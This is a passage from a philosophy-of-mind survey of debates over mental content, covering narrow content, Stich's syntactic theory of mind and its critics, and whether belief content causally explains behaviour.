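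Egan replied that Marr's theory of vision itself does not classify states by what they represent. Marr described the mathematical function that the visual system computes, the algorithm that computes it and the hardware that runs the algorithm. All three would be the same in Burge's imaginary world. At an early stage, the system's states describe blobs and line endings in the image, not objects. In her view, Marr's descriptions of what the later stages represent only help readers understand the theory, much like the familiar notions Niels Bohr used to present his theory of the atom.

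Gabriel Segal took a third position, that the states have content general enough to cover their causes in both worlds. Egan objected that such content would have to be a long list of alternatives, and that it is hard to see what the list would explain.

Her own account makes it difficult to keep the surroundings out of the theory completely. She says that a theory of vision should help us understand how vision contributes to a person's success in her environment, and that Marr's descriptions of what the states represent do this. If a theory of vision is partly meant to do this, it seems odd to treat those descriptions as mere presentation. But she is surely right that the same machinery would run in both worlds. She concludes that whether a theory should include the surroundings depends on what psychologists want to explain. Theories of the mechanism behind an ability will probably ignore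 them, while theories of how people behave in a particular setting, as in social psychology, probably won't. This is not enough for Stich, because he needed the premise to hold for any psychology that explains behaviour.

Externalism is the view that explanatory psychological states depend partly on a thinker's surroundings. Egan's later paper *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* argues against it but describes it as clearly gaining influence. Burge has since made a stronger claim in the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*, where he holds that perceptual psychologists had been assuming externalism all along without stating it.

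### Narrow content and the two-factor view

Fodor's way of saving content was to distinguish two kinds. Wide content, the ordinary kind, depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Narrow content is whatever physical duplicates must share. Fodor noticed that if Oscar's twin had been in Oscar's surroundings, his "water" thoughts would have been about H₂O, and that in the twin's surroundings Oscar's would have been about XYZ. So he proposed that the narrow content of a thought is a function in the mathematical sense. Its input is a set of surroundings, and its output is a wide content. For the thought that both twins express as "Water is wet", two rows of the function are:

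| Surroundings | Wide content |
|---|---|
| Earth, where H₂O fills the lakes | that H₂O is wet |
| Twin Earth, where XYZ fills the lakes | that XYZ is wet |

(The formulas only identify the liquids, and neither twin needs to know any chemistry.) Each twin is in only one of these situations, but the function describes both. Two thoughts have the same narrow content only if their functions agree for all surroundings.

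It is hard to say what the twins both think. It can't be that water is wet, because only Oscar thinks that. Fodor accepted that we can't express a narrow content directly and can only mention a sentence that has it. Stich thought this was less of a problem than it seemed, and offered Fodor a notation in which a person believes that [water is wet] if she believes that water is wet or is a physical duplicate of someone who does. Oddly, if one of two duplicates believes that pots are made of aluminium and the other believes that they are made of molybdenum, each has both bracketed beliefs. But the notation does let psychologists write down laws about narrow content.

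On the two-factor view, content has an inner part, which is the state's role in the person's thinking, and an outer part, which is what the state refers to. The outer part can depend on the surroundings and the language community. Brian Loar supported a division of this kind with examples that Egan discusses. In one, a diary entry reads "No swimming today; the water is too rough." We don't know whether the writer lived on Earth or Twin Earth, but we understand why she stayed out of the water, and finding out which planet it was would not improve the explanation.

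Loar's second example is Paul, an English speaker who believes that he has arthritis in his ankles. In Paris he hears about a disease called "arthrite" and comes to believe that he has that too, not realising that it is the French word for arthritis. In English we can report both beliefs only as the belief that he has arthritis in his ankles, but they lead to different conclusions. If he believes, in English, that arthritis should be treated with aspirin, only his English belief about his ankles will lead him to take some.

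If Loar is right, everyday explanations already rely on something twins share, even though the words after "that" in our reports do not capture it. This would weaken the autonomy argument, because our reports could differ while the beliefs that explain behaviour were the same. But Loar's inner factor is a conceptual role, so he still has the old problem of deciding which of a belief's many links count. Fodor said his narrow content does not need a theory of that kind.

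### Fat syntax

In his 1991 paper, Stich argued that narrow content would be no more useful to psychology than ordinary content. He left open whether narrow content is really content, saying he was not sure what would settle that question. For the sake of argument, he accepted Fodor's assumption that the mind is a kind of computer whose processes respond only to syntax.

A brain state's syntactic type depends on its causal relations, unlike the shape of a written sentence. Stich distinguished two standards for deciding when states in two people belong to the same type. On the standard he called skinny, the states need only interact in the same way with other inner states. On the fat standard, they must also have the same links to stimuli and behaviour. Stich meant his own theory to use fat syntax. Fat syntax is close to the narrow causal role that led to the wrong answer about Mrs. T, but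 he proposed it as a way to classify states for science and did not claim that it matched our ordinary idea of belief.

Fat syntax and narrow content classify beliefs differently, even though physical duplicates share both. Stich returned to Helen Keller to show this. Her belief that there is a cat in the room has the same wide content as a sighted person's and so, on Stich's definition, the same narrow content. But the two beliefs differ in fat syntax because their links to stimuli differ. Two people who reason differently can have beliefs that differ even in skinny syntax, though by common-sense standards those beliefs often have the same content.

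In such cases, if mental processes respond only to syntax, the laws that describe them must distinguish between the two people's beliefs. Laws about narrow content cannot do this, because they put both beliefs in one category. Stich concluded that we cannot state many true generalizations about the mind in terms of narrow content.

Kenneth Taylor objected that, on Fodor's official definition, Keller's belief and the sighted person's might differ in narrow content, because their wide contents might differ in some surroundings. Stich replied that smaller differences between people would then count too, and that perhaps only exact duplicates would end up sharing a narrow content, so laws about narrow content would apply to almost nobody.

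His second complaint was that ordinary content is too unstable for science, since it shifts with context, as it did for Mrs. T. He thought narrow content has the same problem because it is defined in terms of ordinary content. Putnam (1982), in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, made a similar observation about his own Twin Earth example. He would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "water" as "water", but whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating.

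Fodor listed three conditions that a theory's inner states must meet if the theory is to support common-sense psychology. They must be true or false or have some similar semantic property, they must have causal powers, and most of the generalizations of common sense must be true of them. Stich thought that only the second condition was safely met, and he counted the other two against Fodor.

The argument about Keller shows that laws about narrow content would leave out a good deal, but not that no such laws are useful. For example, people who believe there is a cat in the room and are afraid of cats tend to leave. This is true of deaf and blind people too, but stating it in fat syntax would take more than one law.

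## Stich's psychology of uninterpreted formulas

To state laws about fat syntax, we need a way to refer to brain states without saying what those states are about. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stich proposed labelling the states with formulas that have a structure but no meaning. He called this the syntactic theory of the mind, or STM. Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, explains that STM is a view about what theories of how people think should be like, rather than one of those theories.

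Stich also thought that psychologists of the 1970s and early 1980s who treated the mind as a computer were already stating laws about form, even if they talked about beliefs. He made an exception for neural network models, then called connectionist models, which he thought did not fit comfortably with either his account or Fodor's.

### The recipe

Stich gave the psychologist three tasks:

1. Specify a class of formulas. A stock of basic symbols and some rules for combining them give each formula a definite structure, as in formal logic, but nobody assigns the symbols a meaning.
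2. Suppose that each person has a set of brain states that help to cause behaviour, and that some mapping pairs each type of state with a formula.
3. State the laws about these brain states by way of their formulas. A law does not describe two patterns of neural activity and say that one causes the other. It gives a formal relation between two formulas and says that a state with the first causes a state with the second.

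The mapping can differ between people. Quite different patterns of neural activity in Alf and Agnes may both map to the formula `Ga`, as long as each pattern interacts with the person's other states in the way the laws describe.

The formulas don't have to be in the brain. A physicist can use the number 70 to describe a man's mass without implying that there are numerals inside him, and STM can use formulas in the same way. Aydede quotes Stich as saying that his theory does not strictly require sentences in the head, although it is hard to avoid talking as if it did.

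Stich's sketch of such a theory includes B-states, which are roughly analogous to beliefs, and D-states, which are roughly analogous to desires. A B-state and a D-state can have the same formula but different effects, much as believing that the window is open and wanting it to be open lead to different behaviour.

### Alf eats an egg

Crane adapts one of Stich's examples. Alf eats an egg because he believes that eggs are wholesome, believes that this is an egg, and wants to eat wholesome things. In a simple logical notation, the two explanations might look like this:

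| Folk explanation | STM explanation |
|---|---|
| Alf believes that eggs are wholesome | Alf has a B-state with the formula `(x)(Gx → Hx)` |
| He believes that this is an egg | He has a B-state with the formula `Ga` |
| He wants to eat wholesome things | He has a D-state with the formula `(x)(Hx → Kx)` |
| So he wants to eat this egg | So he comes to have a D-state with the formula `Ka` |

A logician would normally read the first formula as "every G is an H", but STM does not read it in any way. The "so" in the last row relies on a law:

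> For any person, name *n* and predicates *P*, *Q* and *R*, if the person has a B-state with the formula `(x)(Px → Qx)`, a B-state with `Pn` and a D-state with `(x)(Qx → Rx)`, then the person comes to have a D-state with `Rn`, provided nothing interferes.

"Name" and "predicate" are just labels for two classes of symbol. If we put `a` for *n*, and `G`, `H` and `K` for the three predicates, the law implies that Alf will come to have the D-state in the last row. The theory needs two more laws to connect these states with the world. Under one, a certain pattern of light reaching Alf's eyes causes the B-state with `Ga`. Under the other, the D-state with `Ka` causes certain movements of his hand and mouth, unless a stronger D-state prevents them.

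Although an egg caused the B-state with `Ga`, this explanation does not treat `G` as meaning egg. Nor does it treat the B-state as true or false. If someone replaces the egg with a wax copy, we would ordinarily say that Alf now has a false belief. At least until he bites into the wax, the STM explanation stays the same and does not describe him as mistaken.

The formulas still have structure, and the law applies to Alf because the symbol `G` occurs in the formulas of both his B-states. If the second formula had been `Ja`, he would not have acquired the D-state with `Ka`, and he might have left the egg alone.

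It is very hard to read the right-hand column without thinking of the left-hand one. Stich also paired his formulas with English sentences when he presented his example. Crane reports that Stich called these correspondences "no part of the STM explanation" and said they served only to show how it could parallel the folk explanation.

### Children, patients and animals

Stich's main argument for STM was that its laws would cover more creatures. If belief reports compare people with the speaker, then the less a subject resembles us, the harder it is to say what she believes. Because we hesitate to say that Mrs. T believes that McKinley was assassinated, the folk law about modus ponens doesn't clearly cover her inference that he is buried in Ohio.

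Aydede quotes the law that Stich offered in its place. In effect, anyone who has a B-state with the formula `A → B`, and acquires one with the formula `A`, will acquire one with the formula `B`. This law doesn't depend on what else Mrs. T remembers. Stich hoped for similar laws about young children, people with brain damage and animals. A dog sniffing at Alf's plate doesn't know that eggs come from birds, so it is awkward to say that it believes there is an egg on the plate. An STM theorist doesn't have to say so, because she only has to find states in the dog that interact as her formulas do.

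Stich thought that two other groups would also cause STM less trouble. Some people use a word with such a complicated history that we can't say what it refers to, or exactly what they believe when they use it. This doesn't matter for STM because reference plays no part in it. Other people reason very differently from us, and the theorist can write different laws for them, with formulas that we could not compare with our own.

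This was a forecast, since Stich's laws were schematic examples, not results about children or dogs. In *What's Wrong with the Syntactic Theory of Mind*, Egan (2022, first published in 1989) denies that syntactic theories capture a wider range of generalizations than content-based ones.

### Crane's dilemma

A brain state has many physical properties, such as its temperature and chemical composition. Crane asks which of them are syntactic. A property is not syntactic just because we can specify it without mentioning meaning, since we can specify temperature that way too.

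Fodor can answer this question because he takes Alf's state to be a belief about eggs. Its syntactic properties are the ones that let it interact with his other thoughts about eggs and produce behaviour that makes sense given those thoughts. We use content to identify the state and its job, and syntax explains how it does that job. Stich cannot give this answer, because he wants a theory that never mentions content.

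Crane accepts, as he notes Fodor does, that we can describe the causes of Alf's behaviour without mentioning content. But he denies that we could discover that a mind has syntax but no meaning. Anyone can invent some shapes and some rules for combining them, and call the rules a syntax. A string in such a system is well formed only because the inventor says so, whereas linguists have to work hard to find out which strings are well formed in a real language.

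Crane then considers two strategies for Stich. In the moderate strategy, the theorist uses folk psychology as a guide and looks for a B-state or D-state that corresponds to each belief or desire. The theorist has to identify these states by what they cause, which in the example is Alf's eating an egg. Crane argues that describing the effect this way already involves content, because Alf might make exactly the same movements during a hallucination, and he would then be doing something different.

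Stich could reply that the behaviour is the same in both cases, just as he would say that twins on different planets behave in the same way. Crane's other example is harder to answer. I can greet a friend by waving, saying "hi", punching him playfully on the arm or pretending to ignore him. These actions have very little in common physically. According to Crane, they are all greetings because they result from states that share some of their content. To explain greetings, STM would have to bring content back into its description of behaviour. If it explains only movements, it no longer does everything that folk psychology does.

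Speech is a particular problem, because people use sentences to express what they think. Stich answered that it was "far from clear" that psychology should explain speech under descriptions that mention meaning. He wanted descriptions of behaviour that would be true of both a person and any physical duplicate, but would not merely describe movements. He admitted that the vocabulary for such descriptions might not exist yet. Crane reasonably finds this unsatisfactory, since the laws of STM need that vocabulary.

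The radical strategy ignores folk psychology. The theorist studies stimuli and movements, and posits whatever inner states best connect them. She defines each syntactic property by its place in her theory, for example as the property that is caused by P2 and causes P3.

Crane objects that we could say the same about a railway. Its basic elements are engines and carriages, a well-formed train consists of an engine and at least one carriage, and the timetable gives the rules. Being the 16.05 from Cambridge to Liverpool Street is then a syntactic property, because a train has it by leaving and arriving at the right times, whatever it looks like. This is absurd, and Crane concludes that if "syntax" means no more than this, we learn nothing about the mind by saying that it has a syntax.

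### Syntax as a pattern of relations

Crane's question assumes that syntactic properties are intrinsic, so that a symbol has them regardless of its surroundings. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, argues that this confuses a symbol's physical form with its syntax. The shape of a written word is intrinsic, and so is the pattern of on-off switches that makes up a symbol in a computer. But whether a word is a noun depends on how it relates to other words in its language, which no one could discover by examining the ink. A spoken sentence and its written version have the same syntax, although they are physically very different.

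Stich agreed with Devitt. He thought that talk of a belief box encourages the mistake by suggesting that we could read a formula from a piece of brain in isolation. In his view, we are justified in assigning formulas to brain states only if some interesting set of causal interactions among the states mirrors the formal relations among the formulas.

This lets Stich say which properties are syntactic. Whether a property of Alf's state is syntactic depends on the pattern of interactions, not on the property alone. In principle, we could check that pattern without mentioning eggs.

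Crane's railway would probably fail this test. If the staff swap one of its carriages for one from another train, the 16.05 still leaves at 16.05, because its movements depend on the timetable and not on which carriages it has. But if we swap the `G` in one of Alf's formulas for a `J`, the law predicts that he will act differently.

But other things that nobody would call syntactic also pass the test. Hydrochloric acid (HCl) reacts with sodium hydroxide (NaOH) to produce salt (NaCl) and water (H₂O). Many similar reactions follow the schema HX + MOH → MX + H₂O, where X and M can stand for various elements. Chemists state these causal laws using formal relations among formulas, yet acids do not have a syntax. So Crane seems to be right that Stich has not justified the word "syntactic". It is less clear that giving up the word would matter much. Crane replies that Stich would still need a way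 of describing inner structure that was neither semantic nor merely physiological, and that he has none. Chemistry suggests that a substantive science can describe structure in terms of recurring parts without giving the parts a meaning.

Another objection is that fat syntax may be too close to meaning. For Devitt, a symbol's syntactic properties depend only on its relations to other symbols in the same system, but fat syntax also includes links to stimuli and behaviour. According to Aydede, Devitt has argued that sorting states in this way captures a narrow kind of meaning, not syntax. If that is right, STM is less of an alternative to theories of content than it appears. Stich's argument about Helen Keller still shows that fat syntax differs from Fodor's version of narrow content.

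### Aydede's parity argument

Aydede presses this resemblance further. He argues that STM identifies inner states in exactly the way that Loar's theory of content does, and so has the same troubles. To show this, he writes an STM theory as one long sentence:

> T[s₁, s₂, …, B(δ₁), B(δ₂), …, D(δ₁), D(δ₂), …, b₁, b₂, …]

Here the s's are types of stimulus, the b's are types of behaviour, and the δ's are formulas. B(δ₁) is the set of physical states that count as B-states with the formula δ₁, and D(δ₁) is the corresponding set of D-states. We can then remove the special terms B and D by saying only that there are two functions, *f* and *g*, that make the sentence true:

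> There are functions *f* and *g* such that T[s₁, s₂, …, *f*(δ₁), *f*(δ₂), …, *g*(δ₁), *g*(δ₂), …, b₁, b₂, …]

Each formula now only marks a position in a network of causes and effects. A person has a B-state with the formula δ if and only if she is in a state that has the causal role T associates with δ. Loar's definition of believing that *p* had the same form, with a proposition in place of the formula.

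Aydede's point about Mrs. T, that general rules of logic cannot distinguish one inner sentence from another, also applies to the question of which roles belong to which formulas. The law about Alf would work just as well with `J` in place of `G` throughout, so we can't use it to determine whether Agnes's state has the formula `Ga` or `Ja`. STM therefore also needs specific laws, such as one corresponding to the step from "cow" to "animal".

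Such a law might hold because people have a further B-state, the counterpart of the belief that all cows are animals. In that case, whether two people's states have the same formula depends on their other B-states, which is the kind of holism that Stich objected to in content. Or the law might hold because of a built-in rule, in which case it covers only people who have the rule.

Mrs. T is a problem either way, because the specific law that links "assassinated" to "dead" in the rest of us no longer holds of her. If we need such laws to identify her B-state, we can't say it has the same formula as ours. Vagueness also returns, since according to Aydede, Stich required a state to obey a substantial number of the theory's laws and admitted that this standard was somewhat vague.

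Stich proposed writing new psychological laws for people very different from us. Aydede replies that a psychologist who uses content can do that too, and that anthropologists routinely describe the beliefs of people in distant cultures.

The argument seriously weakens the claim that Mrs. T's state is of the same type as ours, but it does less to weaken Stich's explanation of her inference about Ohio. The law behind that explanation applies to any formulas `A` and `B`, so we only need to find that one of her states interacts with another in the way that `A` interacts with `A → B`, even if we don't know which formula her state shares with other people's. STM can therefore explain some of her reasoning even if it can't match her states with ours one by one.

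It also seems to keep an advantage over belief reports as Stich understood them, since the truth of such a report can depend on who is speaking. An STM theorist compares the subject with a fixed set of laws, which may be based on healthy adults and fit a child badly, but do not change with the speaker.

These advantages are smallest where STM has to explain behaviour. The law about modus ponens relates B-states only to other B-states, not to movements. To explain why Alf, Agnes and a toddler all pick up their eggs, the theory needs a law linking D-states with a particular formula, such as `Ka`, to the kind of behaviour they cause. The theorist must then be able to say that all three have a D-state with this formula, which is the problem Aydede raises, and that they are all doing the same thing, which is the problem Crane raises.

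Aydede also argues that nobody could construct an STM theory without talking about beliefs early on. That is probably true, since it would be difficult to look for Alf's B-states without first asking what he thinks about eggs. But scientists often start with ideas that their finished theories don't need, so this objection does not show that the finished theory would have to mention content.

### What Stich later withdrew

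In his 1991 paper, Stich said that his official thesis was only that a serious scientific psychology should not use the ordinary notions of belief and desire. This does not imply that beliefs don't exist, or even that common-sense psychology is far from the truth, just as the absence of "weed" from botanical theory does not imply that there are no weeds. STM is easy to mistake for an argument that there are no beliefs, given the subtitle of Stich's 1983 book, *The Case Against Belief*.

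The stronger conclusion, that beliefs do not exist, requires a further step from the claim that folk psychology is badly mistaken. Stich and Ravenscroft had found few explicit arguments for such a step, and Stich stopped defending it in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996). The step depends on how words like "belief" get their reference. If "belief" refers only to things that fit most of what folk psychology says about them, and folk psychology is badly wrong, then the word refers to nothing. But if a word can refer through its causal history, people can be badly wrong about the things they are referring to. Astronomers who thought that the stars were fixed to a crystal sphere, for example, were still referring to real stars. Stich came to doubt that a theory of reference could settle whether beliefs exist.

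Stich did not have to accept, in giving up this step, that folk psychology is correct or that science should state its laws in terms of content. The case for STM does not rely on the step, because STM is about which terms belong in scientific laws. A psychologist could accept STM, explain Alf's breakfast with uninterpreted formulas, and still say truly that Alf believes eggs are wholesome.

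## The witness who runs to a telephone: does explaining behaviour need content?

A passer-by sees that a car has crashed, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the American emergency number can predict the next digit. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this case to argue that a psychology without content would miss important patterns in what people do. If he was right, Stich's uninterpreted formulas cannot replace explanations in terms of belief and desire.

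The ordinary explanation is that the witness thinks somebody may be hurt, wants help, and believes that dialling 911 is the way to get it. Predicting the third digit she dials is not a very demanding test of this explanation, since we might predict it nearly as well from a record of past calls. The explanation is more useful for predicting what she would do in situations the record leaves out. If the line is dead, she will probably look for another telephone or stop a passing car. If a police officer tells her that an ambulance is coming, she will probably hang up. If she notices a film crew across the road, she may not finish dialling.

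### What the callers have in common

Pylyshyn's argument depends on the many routes that lead to the same call. One person sees the crash, another hears it from indoors, and a third reads a note pushed under the door. They may have learned the emergency number from a parent, a poster or a television series. One presses the buttons with a finger and another uses the end of a pencil. A physical description would give a different causal story for each caller, and we could not use it to predict what someone who found out in some new way would do. The callers all believe that there has been an accident and that 911 is the number for help, and a theory that cannot include these beliefs misses the pattern in their behaviour.

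Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, makes the same point about behaviourists, the psychologists who tried to explain behaviour without mentioning beliefs. To recruit subjects, a behaviourist puts up a poster promising money or course credit to anyone who comes to the laboratory at a certain time. He expects people to come, and would expect it just as much if he had worded the poster differently. An unlimited number of sentences would work, and they share no physical property that sets them apart from other sentences. They belong together because they mean the same thing, or at least lead readers to the same belief. So the behaviourist relies on meaning whenever he recruits subjects, even though his theory leaves it out.

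The witness may also have blinked at the bang, and explaining some behaviour, like that blink, does not need content. In *Computation and cognition*, Pylyshyn (1980) proposed that we can treat a function as part of the mind's fixed machinery if it is "cognitively impenetrable", meaning that goals, beliefs, inferences and tacit knowledge cannot influence it. If the witness had known about the film crew, she presumably would still have blinked but would not have made the call.

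Pylyshyn later distinguished three levels of explanation, and illustrated them with a computer that runs a model of the economy. If the model wrongly predicts a change in the economy, we look for an economic factor that it got wrong. If the program has a bug, we look at the program, and if the power fails, we look at the electronics. He thought people also have a physical level, a level of symbols and a level of knowledge, each with its own generalizations. Stich could accept the first two levels, but he and Pylyshyn disagreed about whether psychology needs the third.

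### Do the callers also share a formula?

In his 1983 book, Stich replied that an argument against physiological explanations of behaviour is not by itself an argument against STM. Like explanations in terms of belief, the laws of STM ignore physical differences between callers.

Suppose seeing the crash and hearing about it both lead to a B-state with the formula `Ha`. One law can then cover every caller's transition from `Ha`, together with a suitable D-state, to the next step. The theory needs several laws to cover the ways people find out, but content-based psychology needs those too, since it also has to explain how light and sound lead to the belief that there has been an accident.

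The argument counts against STM only if the callers' inner states also differ in form, and such callers are surprisingly hard to find. Suppose one witness thinks the driver is trapped and another thinks a cyclist is bleeding. Their B-states have different formulas, perhaps `Td` and `Bc`. But if further laws take `Td` to `Hd` and `Bc` to `Hc`, a general rule of logic can take both witnesses to `(∃x)Hx`, which a logician would read as "something is H". Both then have a B-state with the same formula, and the same law can cover them from there on.

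The argument is stronger for people whose inner states never come together in this way. A small child whose teacher has told her to dial 911 if a grown-up won't wake up has few of the paramedic's beliefs about injuries and ambulances. Her state connects to other states quite differently from the paramedic's, and it may lead to different behaviour: she runs to a neighbour, while the paramedic kneels beside the driver. A deaf witness sends a text message. All three still fit the generalization that people who think somebody is badly hurt tend to try to get that person help. Stich could state this generalization in terms of form only if their states had causal roles similar enough to share a formula. That would bring back the difficulty Aydede raised about Mrs. T, of matching one person's states with another's. Crane's problem about greetings would arise too, because running to a neighbour,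 kneeling and texting have little in common except their purpose.

The law about content is much vaguer, though. We cannot use it to predict which of these things a given person will do, and it is not clear exactly what the child believes. Stich could fairly say that more precise laws about form would predict each person's behaviour better. They may, but laws that treat the child, the paramedic and the deaf witness separately leave out what the three have in common.

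### Egan's criticism and Stich's later view

Besides denying that STM captures anything extra, Egan claimed in 1989 that a large class of behavioural regularities, which content-based theories explain easily, "appear to be beyond" the reach of syntactic ones. The response to the recruiting poster seems to be one of these regularities. An STM theorist can explain why a particular reader turns up, given that reader's B-states and D-states. She cannot say that the experimenter could have used any sentence with the same meaning, because her theory does not mention meaning. At best she can say that all those sentences lead to states with the same formula, but then she has to specify the sentences.

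Whether STM captures anything that a rival theory misses depends on what kind of content the rival uses. Stich's best example, Mrs. T's inference about Ohio, is a problem for a theory that follows our everyday judgements about belief, but it may not be one for a theory like Fodor's, on which content does not depend on a person's other beliefs. Aydede complains that Stich failed to distinguish these possibilities because he assumed that a psychology that uses content must use the everyday notion unrevised.

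In 1983 Stich assumed that all serious psychology would gradually turn into computational theories. In the later *Replies to Critics*, he calls this assumption naive and says he sees no reason to expect it to come true. He points to research on the shortcuts and errors in people's judgements, on how children come to understand other minds, and on why autistic children have difficulty with this. Psychologists in these fields talk about beliefs and desires all the time, and their work is flourishing. He concludes that scientific psychology does seem to use content, even everyday content.

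Stich was not sure of this, partly because "content" may have more than one meaning. The philosopher Robert Cummins had argued that computational theories use a notion of representation quite unlike the everyday one. A scientist modelling Mrs. T's vision, for example, would say that her visual states represented the same things before and after she lost her memory, although everyday judgements about her beliefs changed. Stich doubted that the psychologists who study judgement and child development also used a special notion, but he said nobody had examined their explanations closely enough to know.

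He was also puzzled by their success. If he was right in 1983, everyday talk of content is vague, varies with the context and the speaker, and can group together very different states of a physicist, a patient and a dog. That should hinder good science, but apparently it doesn't. Perhaps his account of everyday talk was wrong. He had relied on his own intuitions and those of a few colleagues and graduate students, and he had since come to doubt that philosophers' intuitions are a good guide to how other people talk.

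### The soprano and the glass

None of this shows that content causes anything. As Aydede notes, Stich made two separate claims: that content is unfit for science, and that psychology needs only syntax. If the second is true, psychology doesn't need content, even if content is fit for science.

Pylyshyn points out how strange it would be for content to be a cause. People come to a lecture room because they believe there will be a talk, and this belief explains why they come even if the speaker never arrives. King Arthur's knights rode out because they were looking for the Holy Grail, whether or not there was one. Something that does not exist can't cause behaviour. Pylyshyn proposes that the mind encodes its beliefs in physical symbols, whose physical form produces the behaviour. Crane similarly describes inner sentences as "causal surrogates" for content, which interact in a way that mirrors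 the logical relations among the contents.

This solution brings back the worry that content plays no part in causing behaviour. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, lists two important features of representations: their physical form, which gives them causal powers, and their content. The physical form seems to be enough to cause behaviour without the content.

Fred Dretske illustrated the worry with a soprano who sings a word on a high note and breaks a glass. The word has a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the note's pitch and loudness. It would still have broken if the word had meant something else or nothing at all. Perhaps the witness's inner sentence likewise moves her finger regardless of what the sentence is about.

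The two cases differ in whether content helps us predict what happens. If the soprano sings the same word an octave lower, the glass survives, and if she sings a different word at the same pitch, it breaks, so knowing what her words mean doesn't help us predict what will happen to the glass. Knowing what the witness believes, however, helps a great deal in predicting what she will do. If somebody persuades her that the crash is a stunt, she will behave differently. The obvious reply is that nobody can persuade her of this without also changing the form of her inner states, and that the change of form alone explains the change in her behaviour. Fodor, Dretske himself, and Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit each tried to show that content still matters.

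### Fodor: laws about content, mechanisms of form

Fodor begins his answer by comparing psychology with other sciences, such as economics. The law of supply and demand holds only if nothing interferes, and only because of what particular people do with particular things. Pylyshyn makes the same comparison, and notes that a payment may be a handful of coins or a code sent over a network. No physical law covers exactly the events that count as payments, but economists would not conclude that prices have no effects.

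Fodor's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. A property makes a causal difference if there are causal laws that connect having that property with certain effects.
2. These laws may need a lower-level mechanism to make them hold, and the mechanism may vary from case to case.
3. There are laws that connect beliefs and desires with certain contents to certain actions.
4. So the contents of beliefs and desires make a causal difference, although the mechanism responds only to form.

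The first step is the weakest. A fall in a barometer's reading regularly comes before a storm but does not cause it, because falling air pressure causes both. Fodor can say that this regularity is not a causal law, and the usual way to show this is to push the needle down by hand and see that no storm follows. But to apply the same test to content, we have to imagine changing what the witness's state is about without changing its form. Her double on a distant planet, who has seen a different car crash, has a belief about a different driver but still dials 911.

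Which driver her belief is about therefore seems to make no difference to the movement of her finger. We can't apply the same test to any narrow content the two women's beliefs share, because changing that content would mean changing something inside one of them. Similarly, we can't change the temperature of a gas while leaving the motion of its molecules as it was, which is one reason we don't treat temperature as a mere sign of that motion. Fodor's answer is therefore more convincing for narrow content, if there is such a thing, than for wide content. He could reply that psychologists don't have to deal with doubles on other planets, and that on Earth content and form go together reliably enough for the laws to hold. The laws would then be useful for predicting behaviour, but that wouldn't show that wide content causes it, since a barometer helps predict a storm without causing it.

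### Dretske: why the mechanism has the wiring it has

Dretske thought that the question "What made her finger move?" left out the part of the explanation that needs content. He distinguished a triggering cause from a structuring cause, which explains why one thing leads to another. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ring. The structuring cause is the work of the electrician who connected the button to the bell years ago, which explains why pressing it rings a bell and doesn't open the garage.

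Content, on this view, helps to explain how the mind came to have the connections it has. Take a rat that can get food by pressing a lever, but only while a tone is sounding:

1. Some state of the rat's brain occurs when the tone sounds and rarely at other times, so the state indicates the tone.
2. At first the rat presses the lever at random, and gets food only if the tone is sounding.
3. The food strengthens the connection between that brain state and pressing the lever. It strengthens this connection, and not one between pressing the lever and some other state, because this state indicates the tone.
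4. The state now has the job of indicating the tone, and Dretske held that this is what it represents.
5. So what the state is about is part of the reason why it makes the rat press the lever.

The soprano's case is different. The glass is fragile because of how somebody made it, and the meaning of her words played no part in that.

The rat example shows that content can help explain behaviour even though only physical form triggers it. This answer is harder to apply to the witness. She has never seen this crash before, so no reward can have strengthened a connection between the belief that this driver is hurt and dialling 911. Dretske could say that the parts of her belief have their own histories, but then he would have to explain how a new combination of those parts has the right effects, and most human beliefs are new combinations.

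Dretske's account also has a problem about time. The food strengthened the connection because earlier states of that type had indicated the tone. If the experimenter fools the rat today with a recording of a different sound, the state still makes it press the lever. The connection is there because of what such states used to indicate, not because of what today's state indicates. Similarly, an exact duplicate of the witness that came into existence a minute ago would finish dialling, even though it had never learned anything and so, on Dretske's account, had no beliefs about accidents. Dretske could accept this, because his account was never meant to show that moving a finger requires content. But then it does not explain what the content is doing now.

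### Jackson and Pettit: the flask that cracks

Jackson and Pettit dropped the assumption that content must itself produce behaviour in order to explain it. They imagined a sealed flask that cracks as the water inside heats up. Particular molecules break the glass by hitting a weak point, yet we normally say that the flask cracked because the water was so hot. The temperature does not strike the glass in addition to the molecules. But at that temperature, it was almost certain that some molecules would hit the glass hard enough to break it, even if those particular ones hadn't.

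They called this a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that certain things will happen although the electronics makes them happen. In the same way, the witness's belief and desire ensure that she has some inner state that will lead her to call for help. We don't need to know which state it is, and describing it would leave out the useful fact that she would still have called if she had heard the crash and not seen it, even if a somewhat different brain state had then moved her finger.

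This answer fits Pylyshyn's case best because it explains why ignoring the differences between callers is useful. It also works for wide content. Anyone who believes that a certain driver is hurt must have some inner state that makes this true of her. That state will usually have the right sort of effects, even though her double's belief about another driver would have had the same effects.

"Ensure" is too strong a word for what beliefs do, because some witnesses freeze and some assume that somebody else has already called. This isn't a special problem for content, since a thick enough flask would not have cracked either, but it does mean that the explanation depends on conditions it leaves out. Such explanations can also be made too easily. "She was in a state that leads people to dial 911" guarantees a suitable cause but explains almost nothing. An explanation that mentions her belief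 is better, because the same belief would lead her to do something else if she wanted something else. If she had been a burglar who didn't want the police to come, she might have run away.

### Is form any less idle than content?

Jackson and Pettit's reasoning also raises a problem for Stich. If temperature causes nothing because the molecules produce all the effects, then an inner symbol's form causes nothing either. In a computer, voltages produce the effects, and two machines can run the same program with different voltages. STM's formulas are even further from the physical causes, since many different kinds of brain state could have the same formula. So if content causes nothing just because something more basic produces the movement, the same is true of syntax, and Stich cannot use this reason to prefer syntax to content.

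He could appeal to the reason behind his autonomy argument, since the content of the witness's belief may depend on which driver was in the car. But that is an objection only to wide content.

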